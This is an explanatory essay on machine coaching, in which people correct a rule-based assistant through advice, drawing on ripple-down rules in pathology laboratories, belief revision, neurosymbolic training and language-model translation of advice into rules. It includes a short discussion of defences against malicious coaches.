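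In a 2016 experiment, Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and two colleagues asked participants to solve reasoning problems and justify their answers. They then showed each participant one of their own arguments as if it were someone else's. More than half of those who didn't notice the trick rejected the argument, and they rejected bad arguments more often than good ones. A coach who reads an assistant's explanation is similarly judging someone else's argument.

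This supports only part of what a coach does. The owner only has to judge when telling the assistant "I have no such rule", but telling it that the spouse may interrupt means producing a rule that is general enough to be useful and narrow enough to be safe. The theory predicts that people will do this lazily, as the owner did with the first version, which led to the 3 a.m. calls.

People are also less strict with arguments they like. In a 1979 experiment at Stanford, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two studies, one on each side. Both groups found the study that agreed with them more convincing. Coaches may likewise accept a poor reason for a decision they wanted anyway, and so miss right decisions made for wrong reasons. *Abduction and Argumentation for Explainable Machine Learning* considers the central role of argument in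 human reasoning solidly confirmed, but this doesn't show how tiring it is to coach a machine.

In a master's thesis that Michael supervised, *The effect of argumentation on cognitive functions at human-machine interaction*, Tsiraki (2022) tried to measure the effort directly. In an online experiment, 258 people answered nine probability puzzles each, and after each answer a program gave the correct one with an explanation. One group only read the explanation. Another justified its own answer before seeing the program's, and a third replied to the program's explanation with its own reasons, which is closest to coaching. All participants had to press the space bar whenever they heard the letter D, on the assumption that people under more mental load would miss more letters.

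The groups had similar success rates at this (26, 26 and 29 percent), and the differences were not statistically significant. This is only weak evidence that the tasks were equally demanding, because many participants ignored the letters, and the letters came while people were rating their confidence, not while they were writing their reasons. Tsiraki concluded that the measurement was not effective.

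Her other result is more worrying for coaching. People who only read the explanation changed their answer 16 percent of the time. Those who gave reasons changed none of their 1,548 answers, although 992 were wrong and the program had just told them so. Tsiraki counts this as consistency, but it could equally be stubbornness. A result of exactly zero could also mean that the software failed to record changes. If the effect is real, it may be hard to persuade a coach to give up a mistaken rule after putting it into words.

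The participants, however, were solving puzzles, not correcting a system's rules. Markos (2020), in *Application of the machine coaching paradigm on chess coaching*, came closer to the real task with a coaching interface for chess, on which professional players and chess coaches gave feedback. Laboratories have also recorded how long experts take to add a rule with ripple-down rules, but those experts follow a different procedure.

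No study from 2023 to 2026 appears to have measured how much advice people give as coaches in Michael's method, or how hard they find it. In *Argumentation and Machine Learning*, a survey of the wider field, Rago, Čyras and colleagues (2024) called the lack of user studies a "crucial gap". *Neural-Symbolic Integration with Evolvable Policies* (2026) uses Michael's rule format, but its new rules come from mutations in a simulated evolution rather than from a person.

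Researchers have tested people on related tasks, with mixed results. In *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look does not always improve human-AI team's classification accuracy* (2024), 18 machine learning experts judged whether an image classifier was right. Those who could redirect the classifier's attention to other parts of the picture and see its new prediction judged correctly 73.6 percent of the time, against 72.7 percent with a fixed explanation, which is no real improvement. *Clarify* (2024) lets non-experts correct a trained model's misconceptions in ordinary language. It aims to show that this works even with little input, since the effort required often keeps users from helping to develop models.

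In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), participants could change the concepts that a network had recognised in its input and watch the prediction change. The experts among them did this less and less over time. The study attributes the decline mainly to their growing understanding of how the model behaved, although it can't entirely rule out that they lost interest. Either could happen without the model improving. The owner of a phone assistant may likewise have stopped objecting because they got used to its mistakes, so they should review the calls before counting a fortnight without objections as a clean run.

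## Keeping a growing rule base correct

The owner of a phone assistant with seven rules can read the whole policy in a minute and notice that the spouse's calls will also ring at three in the morning. With 600 rules, there are 179,700 pairs that could interact, and two rules can interact without mentioning each other if both depend on "at work". By then the owner has also forgotten why many of the rules exist. A rule that silences one area code may date from a week of nuisance calls three years ago, or it may be the only thing still stopping them. Without a record of why the rule was added, the safe choice is to leave it alone and add another, so the policy grows and becomes harder to understand. In *Development and Verification of Rule Based Systems*, Zacharias (2008) surveyed about 60 developers, most of whom found rule-based systems harder to debug than ordinary programs.

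### The thyroid system that was never finished

Garvan ES-1, an expert system at the Garvan Institute of Medical Research in Sydney, interpreted thyroid hormone tests and added comments to the reports sent to general practitioners. According to *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009), it was one of the first four medical expert systems in routine use, and its developers maintained it continuously from 1984 until at least 1989. Paul Compton, who worked on it, reported that there was always one more important change to make.

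Compton and his colleague Bob Jansen came to think that the trouble arose because experts who are asked for a rule justify their conclusion instead of reporting how they reached it. The justification depends on who is asking and what the alternative is. Suppose an endocrinologist concludes that a patient's thyroid gland is failing. She points out the low level of thyroid hormone to a colleague who thinks the patient is healthy. If the colleague suspects the pituitary gland instead, she points out the high level of TSH, the hormone the pituitary uses to stimulate the thyroid, because a failing pituitary would not produce so much of it. An engineer who writes down only one of these answers gets a rule that is too broad.

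The usual repair was to tighten the conditions of the old rule, but this could introduce errors in other reports that the rule had handled correctly. To catch these errors, Compton and Jansen used a store of *cornerstone cases*, the cases that had required earlier changes. After every edit, the developers checked the system's interpretation of all of them. The checks revealed errors that the edit had introduced, but the engineer still had to find an edit that avoided them.

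### Correcting one case at a time

Ripple-down rules, which Compton and colleagues developed in response, leave the old rule as it is and attach the correction to it. The expert works through ordinary cases:

1. If the system's conclusion is right, the expert moves on.
2. If it is wrong, the expert gives the right conclusion.
3. The program shows the new case next to the cornerstone case of the rule that went wrong. The expert picks a feature of the new case that the old one lacks.
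4. The program makes this feature the condition of a new rule, attaches the rule at the point where the reasoning ended, and stores the new case as its cornerstone.

The expert never has to decide where the rule belongs or read the other rules. Here is how a phone might learn this way, starting with a single rule that lets every call ring:

| Rule | When the program tests it | Condition | Decision | Cornerstone case |
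|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always | None | Ring normally | None |
| 1 | After rule 0 | In a meeting | Stay silent | Colleague, Tuesday 11:30, in a meeting |
| 2 | If rule 1 does not apply | Midnight to six | Stay silent | Stranger, 3 a.m., at home |
| 3 | If rule 1 applies | Spouse is calling | Ring quietly | Spouse, Tuesday 11:30, in a meeting |

The last rule whose condition holds determines the decision. When the spouse first called during a meeting, the program applied rule 1 and silenced the phone. To correct it, the owner had to name a difference between this call and the colleague's. The owner answered "It's my spouse," which became rule 3. "It's a Tuesday" would have failed, because the colleague had also called on a Tuesday.

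Now the spouse calls at 3 a.m. while the owner is at home. Rule 1 does not apply but rule 2 does, so the phone stays silent. The program never tests rule 3, because it is an exception only to rule 1. In Michael's method, the same advice outranks every rule it conflicts with, including the night-time ban, so the phone rings.

The local exception has a drawback too, because the owner may have to repeat advice. If the spouse calls during a meeting that has run past midnight, rules 1 and 3 both apply and the phone rings. The program does not reach the night-time ban in rule 2, so the owner has to teach the ban again as an exception to rule 3. An owner who wanted the spouse's calls at any hour would have to give permission twice, under rule 1 and under rule 2. Michael's method may apply a correction in situations where the coach did not want it, while ripple-down rules may leave the same mistake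 uncorrected elsewhere. Uncorrected mistakes are a mild problem in a laboratory where an expert reads every report anyway, but they are more annoying for a phone owner, who has to wait for the next bad call.

Michael's language could also express something in between, because it sets priorities for each pair of rules. The assistant could rank the spouse rule above the meeting rule, which caused the complaint, but below the night-time ban. The phone would then ring in the Tuesday meeting and stay silent at 3 a.m., even in the meeting that ran late. The coaching protocol, not the language, puts new advice above everything it contradicts. A more cautious protocol would need its own proof that coaching converges, and the coach would sometimes have to repeat advice that they had meant to apply generally.

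### When one case needs several conclusions

A tree like the phone's gives one decision per case, but a blood test often calls for several comments. *Ripple Down Rules*, a set of lecture slides from the University of New South Wales, includes a sample report on a patient whose cholesterol is 7.3, above the upper limit of 5.5, despite treatment with the drug Zocor. The report suggests considering a higher dose and repeating the test in four weeks. It also suggests checking TSH, because an underactive thyroid may weaken the drug's effect.

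Later versions of ripple-down rules therefore test every rule at the top level and follow the exceptions to each one that applies. Each path ends in its own conclusion. A new rule can affect many stored cases, so comparing the new case with a single old one is no longer enough. The program looks for a cornerstone case whose conclusions the new rule would change and shows it to the expert, who adds a condition that excludes it. The program repeats this until the rule no longer changes the conclusions of any stored case. This could be tedious with thousands of stored cases, but Richards reports that experts usually have a precise enough rule after seeing two or three.

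The expert can also cancel a conclusion without replacing it, by adding a *stopping rule*. In an example from Richards, an expert teaches a program that animals with black spots are leopards, and the program then classifies a spotted toad as a leopard. The expert can add a stopping rule for animals with short back legs. Or the expert can cancel the leopard rule everywhere with a stopping rule that has no conditions, then write a new leopard rule for animals that have black spots and growl. The old rule stays in the tree either way, because pure versions of the method never change or delete a rule.

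The check protects only the stored cases. Suppose the owner had chosen "a family member is calling" as the condition of rule 3. That condition also distinguishes the spouse's call from the colleague's, so the program would have accepted it, and a cousin's calls would have started ringing in meetings. The phone may have correctly silenced the cousin's calls ten times before, but the program did not store them because they never prompted a correction.

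Machine coaching could use the same check. The assistant would save the context of every call that led to advice, rerun all the saved contexts after each new rule, and show the coach any decision or reason that had changed. If one of the saved contexts had involved a penguin, for example, the rerun would have shown at once that "birds fly" overrode the coach's earlier advice about penguins. Rerunning a few hundred contexts takes little time.

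Shared concepts are harder to deal with. Ghassan Beydoun and Achim Hoffmann built nested ripple-down rules, in which each concept has its own tree and other trees can use its conclusion as a condition. Michael's policies use "at work" in a similar way. Beydoun and Hoffmann found that changing one concept made the rest of the rule base hard to keep consistent, and Richards concludes that the extra structure made maintenance harder than in the standard method. The laboratory results below come mostly from systems with flatter rules, so they may make machine coaching look more promising than it is.

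### Four years at St Vincent's

PEIRS, the first system to use ripple-down rules in routine work, wrote comments on chemical pathology results at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney from 1991 to 1995. Its history appears in *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, a draft appendix to a 2021 book by Compton and Byeong Kang. The laboratory issued about 500 reports a day and put comments on about 100 of them. A registrar (a doctor training in the specialty) wrote the rules, and a pathologist checked the comments.

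The registrar prepared about 200 rules before the system went into use and had about 2,000 by the end, adding roughly nine a week for four years while also doing another job. PEIRS could give only one conclusion per case, so a comment on two problems needed its own combined conclusion.

PEIRS's rules were still manageable when it went out of use. The hospital had installed a new information system that could not send cases to PEIRS and receive comments back. Members of the PEIRS group then founded a company, Pacific Knowledge Systems, which still found connecting to a laboratory's own software a major issue in every installation.

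### Logs from 6.3 million cases

The company logged its customers' activity, and the University of New South Wales slides summarise the logs from a very large private pathology practice with laboratories across Australia and in Asia. Pathologists there had built 20 rule bases. The summary covers seven of them, which interpreted 6,302,456 cases. The pathologists added 16,558 rules in 353 hours, an average of 77 seconds per rule.

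That is one new rule for every 381 cases. The slides also give an error rate of 0.2 percent, with a question mark after the word "error". The figure is uncertain because a log of corrections cannot include mistakes that nobody noticed.

The time per rule also seems to stay low as rule bases grow. *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition* (2011), by Compton and three colleagues, showed from the company's logs that experts kept adding rules for years and could add them quickly whatever the rule base's size or age. One rule base reached 3,000 rules in eight years. Its pathologists spent about 28 hours adding rules in the first year and about ten hours or less in each later year, an average of at most about two minutes per rule.

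Like Garvan ES-1, these systems were never finished. The experts were still finding things to correct after eight years, but a correction in year eight took about as long as one in year one. The measured time is so short partly because it starts after the pathologist has read the report and noticed the feature that makes the comment wrong. To add the rule, the pathologist then only has to select that feature on the screen.

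### Seventy-seven seconds against six hours

Other methods supposedly take between 38 and 385 minutes per rule, which would make ripple-down rules 30 to 300 times faster. The range can be reproduced from Zacharias's survey, in which developers described the largest rule base they had worked on in the previous five years. The calculation divides the time spent on the rule base by the number of rules, taking a person-month as 140 hours:

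| Source | Time | Rules | Time per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, means | 9 person-months | 1,969 | 38 minutes |
| Survey, medians | 5.5 person-months | 120 | 385 minutes |
| Laboratory logs, total | 353 hours | 16,558 | 77 seconds |

Neither survey figure is the time per rule of a typical project. The median project by time may not be the median project by size. The means depend heavily on one disease-monitoring system with 63,000 rules, some of which a program had learned from data. That system accounts for about half of all the rules in the survey, and without it the 38-minute figure would roughly double.

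The survey and the logs also measure different things. A developer who recalls five person-months is probably including meetings, design, testing and debugging. The logs cover only the time pathologists spent adding rules, not the days of training, the work of connecting the software to the laboratory, or the writing of any starter rules by the company's staff. The survey's rules also had more conditions, about nine on average, while a correction to a laboratory comment may need only one or two because the rules above it in the tree supply the rest.

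The logs are good evidence that experts can correct a large rule base themselves in a minute or two per rule, but they don't support a precise numerical comparison with other methods. The company supplied the data, and according to the appendix, Compton owns a small share of the company.

### Use since 2020

Richards wrote in 2009 that the company had about 100 rule bases in 14 laboratories, and that they had processed around 30 million reports in total. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, from around 2020, gives figures of more than 90 sites, over 800 rule bases and over 28 million patient reports a year. The largest rule base had about 16,000 rules. Seegene, a Korean laboratory, had recently begun using the method for reports to about 200 small hospitals.

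Development of the product continued after that. Pacific Knowledge Systems' *Knowledge Builder User Guide Ver 8.2* (2021) names Abbott and Philips as distributors. The company is now called Beamtree, according to *Paul Compton's home page* (updated December 2024). More recent usage figures don't seem to be public.

The company reports that its customers issue over 80 percent of patient-specific reports without a human check. In PEIRS, a pathologist read every comment, so any mistake could prompt a new rule. A wrong comment that goes straight to a doctor prompts one only if somebody complains. Laboratories can choose which reports a person must approve, and warnings about unfamiliar cases could help them choose. But if hardly anyone checks the comments, the rule base can stop growing without being correct.

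### When the advice is wrong

In the examples so far, the expert has always been right. Suppose the owner of the phone assistant is tired on Monday, sees the meeting rule in an explanation and says "I have no such rule". The assistant deletes the rule, and by Friday, after several embarrassing meetings, the owner wants it back.

If the assistant treats restoring the meeting rule as new advice, the rule gets the highest priority and overrides the permission for the spouse's calls, which the owner gave long ago and still wants. To undo Monday's mistake, the assistant must restore the old priorities along with the rule. This requires a log of every revision, with its author, its date, the call that prompted it, the coach's own words, and what it removed or reordered. The assistant can then rebuild the policy from the log without Monday's entry, rerun the stored calls, and show the owner which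 decisions change. The log also shows why a rule exists.

Commercial ripple-down rules have moved towards this. Pacific Knowledge Systems' *New Features in RippleDown* (2016) describes an audit trail in which users can compare a rule with its earlier versions. The same release lets experts edit the conditions of old rules, which the pure method forbids. After an edit, the expert is supposed to review each cornerstone case whose interpretation would change, in views that show the case before the edit, after it, and the differences. Experts evidently wanted to fix bad rules as well as add exceptions to them, and the stored cases made that safer.

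### Coaches who disagree

Two pathologists may disagree about whether a patient with a borderline result should repeat the test in four weeks or three months. If the system always follows the newest advice, each pathologist overrides the other in turn, and the patient's report depends on which of them gave advice last.

Ripple-down rules expose the conflict by requiring the second pathologist to name a feature that separates the new patient from the first pathologist's cornerstone case. If there is a real difference, such as the patient's age, both pathologists were right and the rule base now contains the distinction. If the second pathologist can't find one, they can't add the rule without changing the conclusion for the cornerstone case, and they should talk to their colleague. Machine coaching would get the same benefit if each stored case were labelled with the coach's name.

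Another remedy is to rank the coaches. A rule r then overrides a conflicting rule s if r's coach has the higher rank, or if the two coaches have equal rank and r is newer. This stops a trainee from accidentally undoing the laboratory head's advice, but also from adding a legitimate exception. If the head has taught "birds fly", no junior colleague can teach the system that penguins don't. It would be better for the system to let a junior coach propose the exception, show the head which stored cases it would change, and give it the head's rank if the head approves. Rank could also depend on the subject, since an endocrinologist's seniority is a poor reason to prefer their view of a kidney test.

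### Malicious advice

Michael's guarantee covers only coaches who object honestly and according to their own policy, so it offers no protection against one who wants to do harm. Such a coach can do damage with a single rule, because new advice overrides whatever it contradicts.

Random testing is a weak defence against malicious rules. Suppose such a rule has 15 conditions, each of which holds independently in half of all contexts. The rule then applies in one context out of 32,768. A run of 149 random cases is enough to rule out an objection rate of 5 percent among up to 100 policies, but it would miss this rule 99.5 percent of the time.

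Reading the rules is a better defence, since they are written in plain words. A strange rule with 15 conditions should attract attention. An attacker could be less conspicuous by changing what counts as an instance of a concept that other rules use. If hospital calls may always interrupt, the rule "a call from this number counts as a hospital call" looks harmless. A reviewer should therefore see both the text of each new rule and what it makes possible in combination with the existing ones.

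The remaining precautions are standard security measures. The system has to verify who is giving advice, or a caller could falsely claim to have the owner's authorisation. Changes to important conclusions should need a second person's approval, and no coach should be able to alter the log. Pacific Knowledge Systems already provides separate tools for building rules, reviewing reports and managing users, and this separation could support such controls.

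### Rules that used to be right

Advice can also go out of date. For example, the owner changes jobs and no longer works from nine to five, or a laboratory buys a new analyser with a different normal range. A rule with a fixed threshold then has to change, but a rule that compares a result with the range printed on the report stays correct.

The cornerstone cases record what the experts wanted when the old analyser was in use, so the program will flag the changes that the experts now need to make. An expert who keeps adding conditions until the old cases are unaffected could end up with a correct rule that applies to nobody. The system should therefore date each stored case and let experts retire it.

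A rule that has not fired for a year may also be worth retiring, but frequency alone is a poor test, because a rule for a rare poisoning may go five years before it first applies to a patient. An expiry date works better when the coach already knows that the advice is temporary, as when a phone should let a plumber's calls through this week.

### What belief revision adds

Philosophers and logicians have studied a cleaner version of these problems since the 1980s under the name of belief revision. The standard theory, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985, starts with a set of beliefs K that contains all its logical consequences. To revise K by a new sentence p, one first gives up enough of K that it no longer implies ¬p, the negation of p, and then adds p:

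K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

The theory requires the revised set of beliefs to contain the new belief p, and to be consistent unless p contradicts itself. If p contradicts nothing in the original set K, one adds it. Otherwise one must remove some beliefs from K to avoid a contradiction. There are usually several ways to do this, and a ranking called *entrenchment* determines which beliefs to remove first.

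Machine coaching meets similar requirements in a different way. When new advice contradicts no existing rule, the assistant here too simply adds it. When the advice contradicts a rule, the assistant keeps both and ranks them, which loses less than deleting the old rule would.

Requiring the result to contain p means always believing the latest speaker. Sven Ove Hansson and others have studied revision without this requirement, where a new sentence can be rejected. A system with ranked coaches needs this kind of theory, because a junior coach's advice will sometimes be overruled. The system should then report the rejection and keep the advice in the log in case the junior coach turns out to be right.

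In 1991, Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon distinguished *revision*, which corrects a mistaken belief about a world that has stayed the same, from *update*, which brings beliefs into line with a world that has changed. The distinction matters for outdated rules. An owner who says "I don't work on Fridays" may mean that the assistant was wrong all along, or that they have just gone part-time. The sentence is the same in both cases, so the assistant has to ask. If it was wrong all along, it should give the stored Friday calls new conclusions. If the owner has just gone part-time, the conclusions were right when the assistant stored them, and it should stop using those calls to test the current policy.

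The theory of belief merging deals with disagreements between equals. Suppose three family members share an assistant and each says whether calls may ring at dinner, in the evening and at night. Two of them say yes to all three, and the third says no to all three. One method minimises the total number of answers that go against someone. The result is yes to everything, which goes against three answers, all from the third person. Another method minimises the largest number for any one person. This leads to a compromise such as yes, yes, no, which goes against the third person twice and each of the others once. The total rises to four, but nobody loses on every point. Logic can describe what each method does, but the family still has to decide which is fair. Both methods count only the answers, while a coach in Michael's sense gives reasons, and a good reason from one person might persuade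 the other two.

Michael acknowledged in 2026 that much of this is missing from work on machine coaching. In his paper on inductive and instructional learning, he points to belief revision for deciding whether to revise a commitment, make an exception to it or suspend it. He lists as open questions how much authority a system should give each source of instruction and how it should adjust that authority over time. He also calls it "largely unexplored" how a system should keep track, over long periods, of commitments from several instructors with different authority. The pathology logs cover long periods, but the specialists who wrote them share a training and a professional standard. A test in a household or a government office would be harder, and nobody appears to have run one.

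## Coaching systems that include neural networks

Until now, the phone assistant has received ready-made facts, with the hour coming from the clock, the caller's number from the phone line and the meeting from the calendar. But people also hold meetings they never put in a calendar, and the phone would have to recognise these from the sound of the room. A second of recorded speech is thousands of numbers, and nobody can write if-then rules for the patterns in them that indicate a meeting, but neural networks can learn to recognise such patterns. The owner's advice poses a similar problem, because the owner speaks in ordinary sentences and the assistant needs formal rules.

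Most practical systems need trained components as well as rules, one to perceive the situation and one to understand the coach. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026), a catalogue of ways to combine language models with rules, similarly assigns perception, language and ambiguity to the model, and whatever someone has to guarantee, audit or explain to the rules. Coaching changes only the rules, so a coach needs to know which mistakes come from the trained components.

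### Rules on top of a neural module

*Coachable AI* (Michael, *ERCIM News*, 2023) puts a neural module underneath the coachable rules. The module takes raw input, such as sound, and produces one number for each concept that the rules can use, so every output has a name that the coach knows. If the number for "in a meeting" is high, the rules receive that as a fact.

A coach who keeps asking why eventually reaches a concept that only the network supplies, which Michael calls irreducible. If the network detects a meeting from the phone's audio, there is no rule behind "in a meeting" for the owner to dispute. Other concepts can come from either the network or a rule, and the two may conflict. For example, the network may classify the owner as not at work based on background noise, while rule r2 implies from the day and hour that they are.

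In such cases Michael treats the network's output as an argument that rules can defeat. A system with little time accepts the output unchallenged, while one with more time looks for arguments against it. He compares these to fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking in people. Treating the output as an argument also relaxes the earlier principle that nothing can dispute a fact, so the owner can overrule a wrong perception with a rule, as long as other evidence satisfies the rule's conditions.

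Both modules have the same three operations:

| Operation | Neural module | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Turns a recording into facts | Turn facts into a decision |
| Abduction | Finds recordings that would produce a given fact | Find facts that would produce a given decision |
| Induction | Changes its weights by gradient descent | Change through machine coaching |

### Training the network from decisions

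A developer could train the network on thousands of recordings labelled "meeting" or "no meeting". Owners won't label recordings, but they do notice when the phone should have been silent. Tsamoura and Michael (2020), in *Neural-Symbolic Integration*, showed how to train the network from the correct decision alone, and a version with Hospedales as a third author followed in 2021. Each training example goes through these steps:

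1. The network gives each fact a probability.
2. Abduction finds every combination of facts from which the rules would produce the correct decision.
3. The program adds up the probabilities that the network gives to these combinations.
4. It computes the loss, L = −ln(sum), which is zero when the sum is 1 and grows as the sum falls.
5. Gradient descent changes the network's weights to lower the loss.

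Gradient descent needs a loss that changes smoothly with the network's outputs, but under logical rules a conclusion either follows or it doesn't. Many earlier methods therefore replaced the logic with a smooth approximation or restricted the rules that people could write. Abduction needs neither because it reduces the rules to a fixed list of acceptable combinations, whose total probability changes smoothly.

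Suppose one rule silences the phone in meetings, another silences it at performances, and the network listens for both. During a real meeting it gives "meeting" a probability of 0.2 and "performance" 0.1, so the phone rings. The owner says it should have been silent. If the program treats the two facts as independent, the possible combinations are:

| Facts | Probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|
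| Meeting only | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | silent |
| Performance only | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | silent |
| Both | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | silent |
| Neither | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | ring |

The three silent combinations add up to 0.28, so the loss is −ln 0.28, or 1.27. A small increase in the probability of "meeting" would lower the loss by 3.2 times the increase, and the factor for "performance" is 2.9. Training pushes both up almost equally because the correct decision is not enough to tell which of them was happening.

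Tsamoura and Michael allow an individual example to come with extra facts, which can settle this. If the program also knows that the owner had no ticket for anything, "meeting only" is the one possibility left, so training raises "meeting" and lowers "performance".

### Chess on a small board

The running example is a version of chess on a three-by-three board with a black king and two different white pieces. The network receives nine images, one per square, and has to identify the pieces. During training it gets only one of three labels for the whole board: the black king can move safely, is stalemated, or is checkmated. The constraints allow 6,160 boards, so each label fits about 2,000 of them on average. Even so, after training on 3,000 boards, the system gave the correct label for 94 percent of test boards.

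Tsamoura and Michael compared their system, NeuroLog, with three earlier ones. Each figure is an average over ten runs, with the training time in brackets:

| Task | NeuroLog | DeepProbLog | NeurASP | ABL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add pairs of digits in a 2×2 grid | 92% (9 min) | 88% (17 min) | 90% (6 min) | 76% (25 min) |
| Evaluate expressions of 3 symbols | 95% (8 min) | 93% (27 min) | 28% (2 min) | 70% (32 min) |
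| Evaluate expressions of 5 symbols | 92% (15 min) | timed out | 18% (4 min) | 6% (41 min) |
| Find paths on a 6×6 grid of road signs | 97% (43 min) | timed out | timed out | timed out |
| Chess | 94% (60 min) | not run | timed out | 0.3% (157 min) |

ABL also uses abduction, but it picks a single explanation for each example. The more explanations there are, the more likely it is to pick a wrong one and train the network on it. As a result, its accuracy falls from 70 to 6 percent when expressions grow from three symbols to five. NeuroLog keeps all the explanations, so the true one is always among them.

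Keeping all the explanations can take a lot of computation. Deciding whether any explanation exists is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, and counting explanations is harder still. NeuroLog saves time by storing the explanations for each label, so in plain chess it computes only three sets. In a coached system, the stored explanations would go out of date whenever the coach changed a relevant rule.

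The program can also keep only the explanations closest to the network's current predictions. For example, if the network identifies a queen, a bishop and the black king but the correct label is stalemate, the closest explanation may be that the bishop is really a rook. On the chess task this cut the training time from 60 to 36 minutes. Because the network's first predictions were nearly random, its accuracy after a thousand training steps was only 51 percent, against 74 percent with all the explanations, but it ended at 93 percent.

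A phone owner would not supply 3,000 corrected decisions, so the developer would have to train the network beforehand. The owner's corrections could then adjust it. Chess and arithmetic also have rules that are certainly correct, whereas the owner's policy is incomplete by design.

### Coach first, then train

Training with an incomplete policy can make an accurate network less accurate. Suppose the spouse calls during a meeting before the owner has taught the assistant r7. The network assigns a probability of 0.95 to a meeting and 0 to a performance, so the phone stays silent. The owner says it should have rung. Under the existing rules, the only explanation for ringing is that there was no meeting. The network gives this a probability of 0.05, so the loss is 3.0, and training strongly pushes the network away from recognising a meeting it had identified correctly.

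If the owner adds r7 first, the phone rings for the spouse whether or not there is a meeting. Every combination of facts then explains the correct decision, so their probabilities add up to 1. The loss is therefore zero, and training does not change the network.

Michael proposes training the neural network after each round of coaching, which is the right order for this case. The owner still has to check the network's facts before adding a rule, because if the network made a mistake, a new rule would only hide it.

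*A neurosymbolic approach to AI alignment* describes a different method, in which people query a trained network in logic and then confirm or reject a constraint on its behaviour. If they confirm it, further training builds the constraint into the network's weights. This can change the network itself, which rules placed on top of it can't do, but the coach can no longer withdraw the correction as a separate rule.

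### From a sentence to a rule

The other trained component has to turn "You may interrupt me when my spouse calls!" into r7. This requires recognising "my spouse calls" as a call from a particular number, which Michael assumes the assistant can do. In the master's thesis *Call assistant*, Papadopoulos (2021) set out to build such an assistant with a voice interface.

Each part of the sentence leaves room for a mistake:

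| Mistake in translation | What happens |
|---|---|
| "When" becomes "only when" | The phone silences everyone else, even outside meetings |
| "My spouse" leads to an old number | The spouse's calls stay silent |
| "Interrupt" becomes a new concept, "may disturb" | Nothing changes, because r6 depends on "may interrupt" |

Ioannou and Michael apply coaching to the translation itself. In 2021 they showed that an expert could build up translation rules from scratch. Their 2024 paper continues this work with the example of a driver, Ethan, who advises his car. When Ethan says "Engage the flood lights when the road is wet", the car replies that it cannot interpret "engage". He explains that he means "activate", and an expert adds a translation rule. The car at least reports the failure, so Ethan knows it hasn't understood him.

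The parser accepts only a very narrow range of sentences. The condition has to use a form of "to be", the consequence has to be a command, and the sentence can't contain pronouns or negation. The owner's sentence about the spouse breaks most of these restrictions. "Activate ringing when Maria is calling" would be closer to what the parser accepts. The expert also has to write the translation rules in logic. Ioannou and Michael left a systematic user study for later.

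### How often language models mistranslate

Language models accept almost any wording, but their mistakes are harder to see. Koumi and Kakas (2026), in *LLM-COGNICA*, use a language model to translate policies into a restricted form of English with fixed patterns such as "IF … THEN", "UNLESS" and "ONLY IF". A second program turns these sentences into arguments and reasons with them. They tested the translation on 550 policies written by other language models, checked every translation by hand, and had to change 203 (37 percent).

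The policies averaged about three sentences. If mistakes were independent, this would mean an error in roughly one sentence in seven. The per-sentence rate is a better guide to coaching, since a coach usually gives one sentence at a time.

The model handled exceptions fairly well but had trouble with the strength of rules. The restricted English marks a strong rule with "ALWAYS", but in ordinary text the strength is often implicit and spread over several sentences. Of the policies that combined ordinary conditions with strong ones, 91 percent needed changes. This is a serious weakness for coaching because the ranking of rules decides every conflict. Michael's protocol avoids part of the problem by ranking the newest advice highest, so the translator doesn't have to infer strength from the wording.

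Koumi and Kakas also used two standard programs to score how similar each translation was in meaning to the original. The scores did little to show which translations needed changes, since between 35 and 40 percent needed them at every level of similarity. Omitting "always" or "only" changes the text very little but can reverse a decision.

*Talk2Prolog* (Fuciarelli, Ferrando and colleagues, 2026) tested translation from English into Prolog, a logic programming language, by checking whether the translated facts and rules gave correct answers to translated questions. The paper's own program, which uses grammar rules and no language model, got 88 percent right. GPT-5.2 got 95 percent right when it received all the sentences at once with a simple instruction, but between 32 and 74 percent when it received them one at a time or with added instructions about grammar.

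Advice arrives one sentence at a time, so the lower range is more worrying for a coach. The drop probably occurs because, without the earlier sentences, the model may use different names for the same concept, such as "may disturb" and "may interrupt". The assistant could reduce this risk by giving the model a list of the concepts already in the policy.

Newer models should do better than these. Koumi and Kakas ran their test with o3-mini, which is several generations old. But a lower error rate would not make the remaining errors easier to notice. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes attempts to turn four norms into code with a model from January 2024. People accepted three of the translations as correct when they were wrong. One concerned the distance between a satellite and the International Space Station. The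 code measured distance along the Earth's surface and ignored altitude, so an object 400 kilometres directly above another counted as in the same place.

Formal checks don't catch this kind of mistake either, because they can confirm that a rule is well formed but not that it is the rule the coach meant. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) tested translations of mathematical statements into the proof-checking language Lean. In one audit, human reviewers judged 47 of 59 translations faithful, and an automatic test of faithfulness agreed with them in 54 cases.

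### Reading the rule back

The simplest safeguard is for the assistant to restate the stored rule in plain language so the coach can object to it. When Ethan advises his car about its traction control, it answers, "I will decrease maximum speed when ESP is inactive." The assistant has to generate this reply from the stored rule. If a language model merely rephrased the coach's sentence, the reply would sound right even if the stored rule was wrong.

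Koumi and Kakas shorten this step by keeping the policy in readable English. The developer can correct a sentence directly, without knowing how the reasoning program works. The program also searches for situations in which the policy supports two incompatible decisions. In their example, the policy has one sentence for always accepting requests from department managers and another for always returning requests that lack the necessary approvals. The program prompts the developer to decide what should happen to a manager's request without approvals.

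Reading back would reveal that "when" had become "only when", and it would reveal an old phone number if the assistant mentioned the number and the owner recognised it. It would not reveal the mistake with "may disturb", because "I may disturb you when your spouse calls" sounds correct.

That mistake shows up only when the assistant runs the rule. Handschuh and colleagues treat every rule a model drafts as a candidate. A program runs the rule on test cases and lists the conclusions it would change, and a person then decides whether to adopt it. This is similar to the check against cornerstone cases in ripple-down rules.

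The phone could combine the two checks in one reply: "Calls from the number ending in 42 may now interrupt you at any hour. Last month, this would have let through three calls during meetings and one at 3 a.m." If the translation had used the wrong concept, no past decision would change, and the owner would know something was wrong. Seeing the 3 a.m. call listed would also prompt the owner to add the night-time exception before it was needed.

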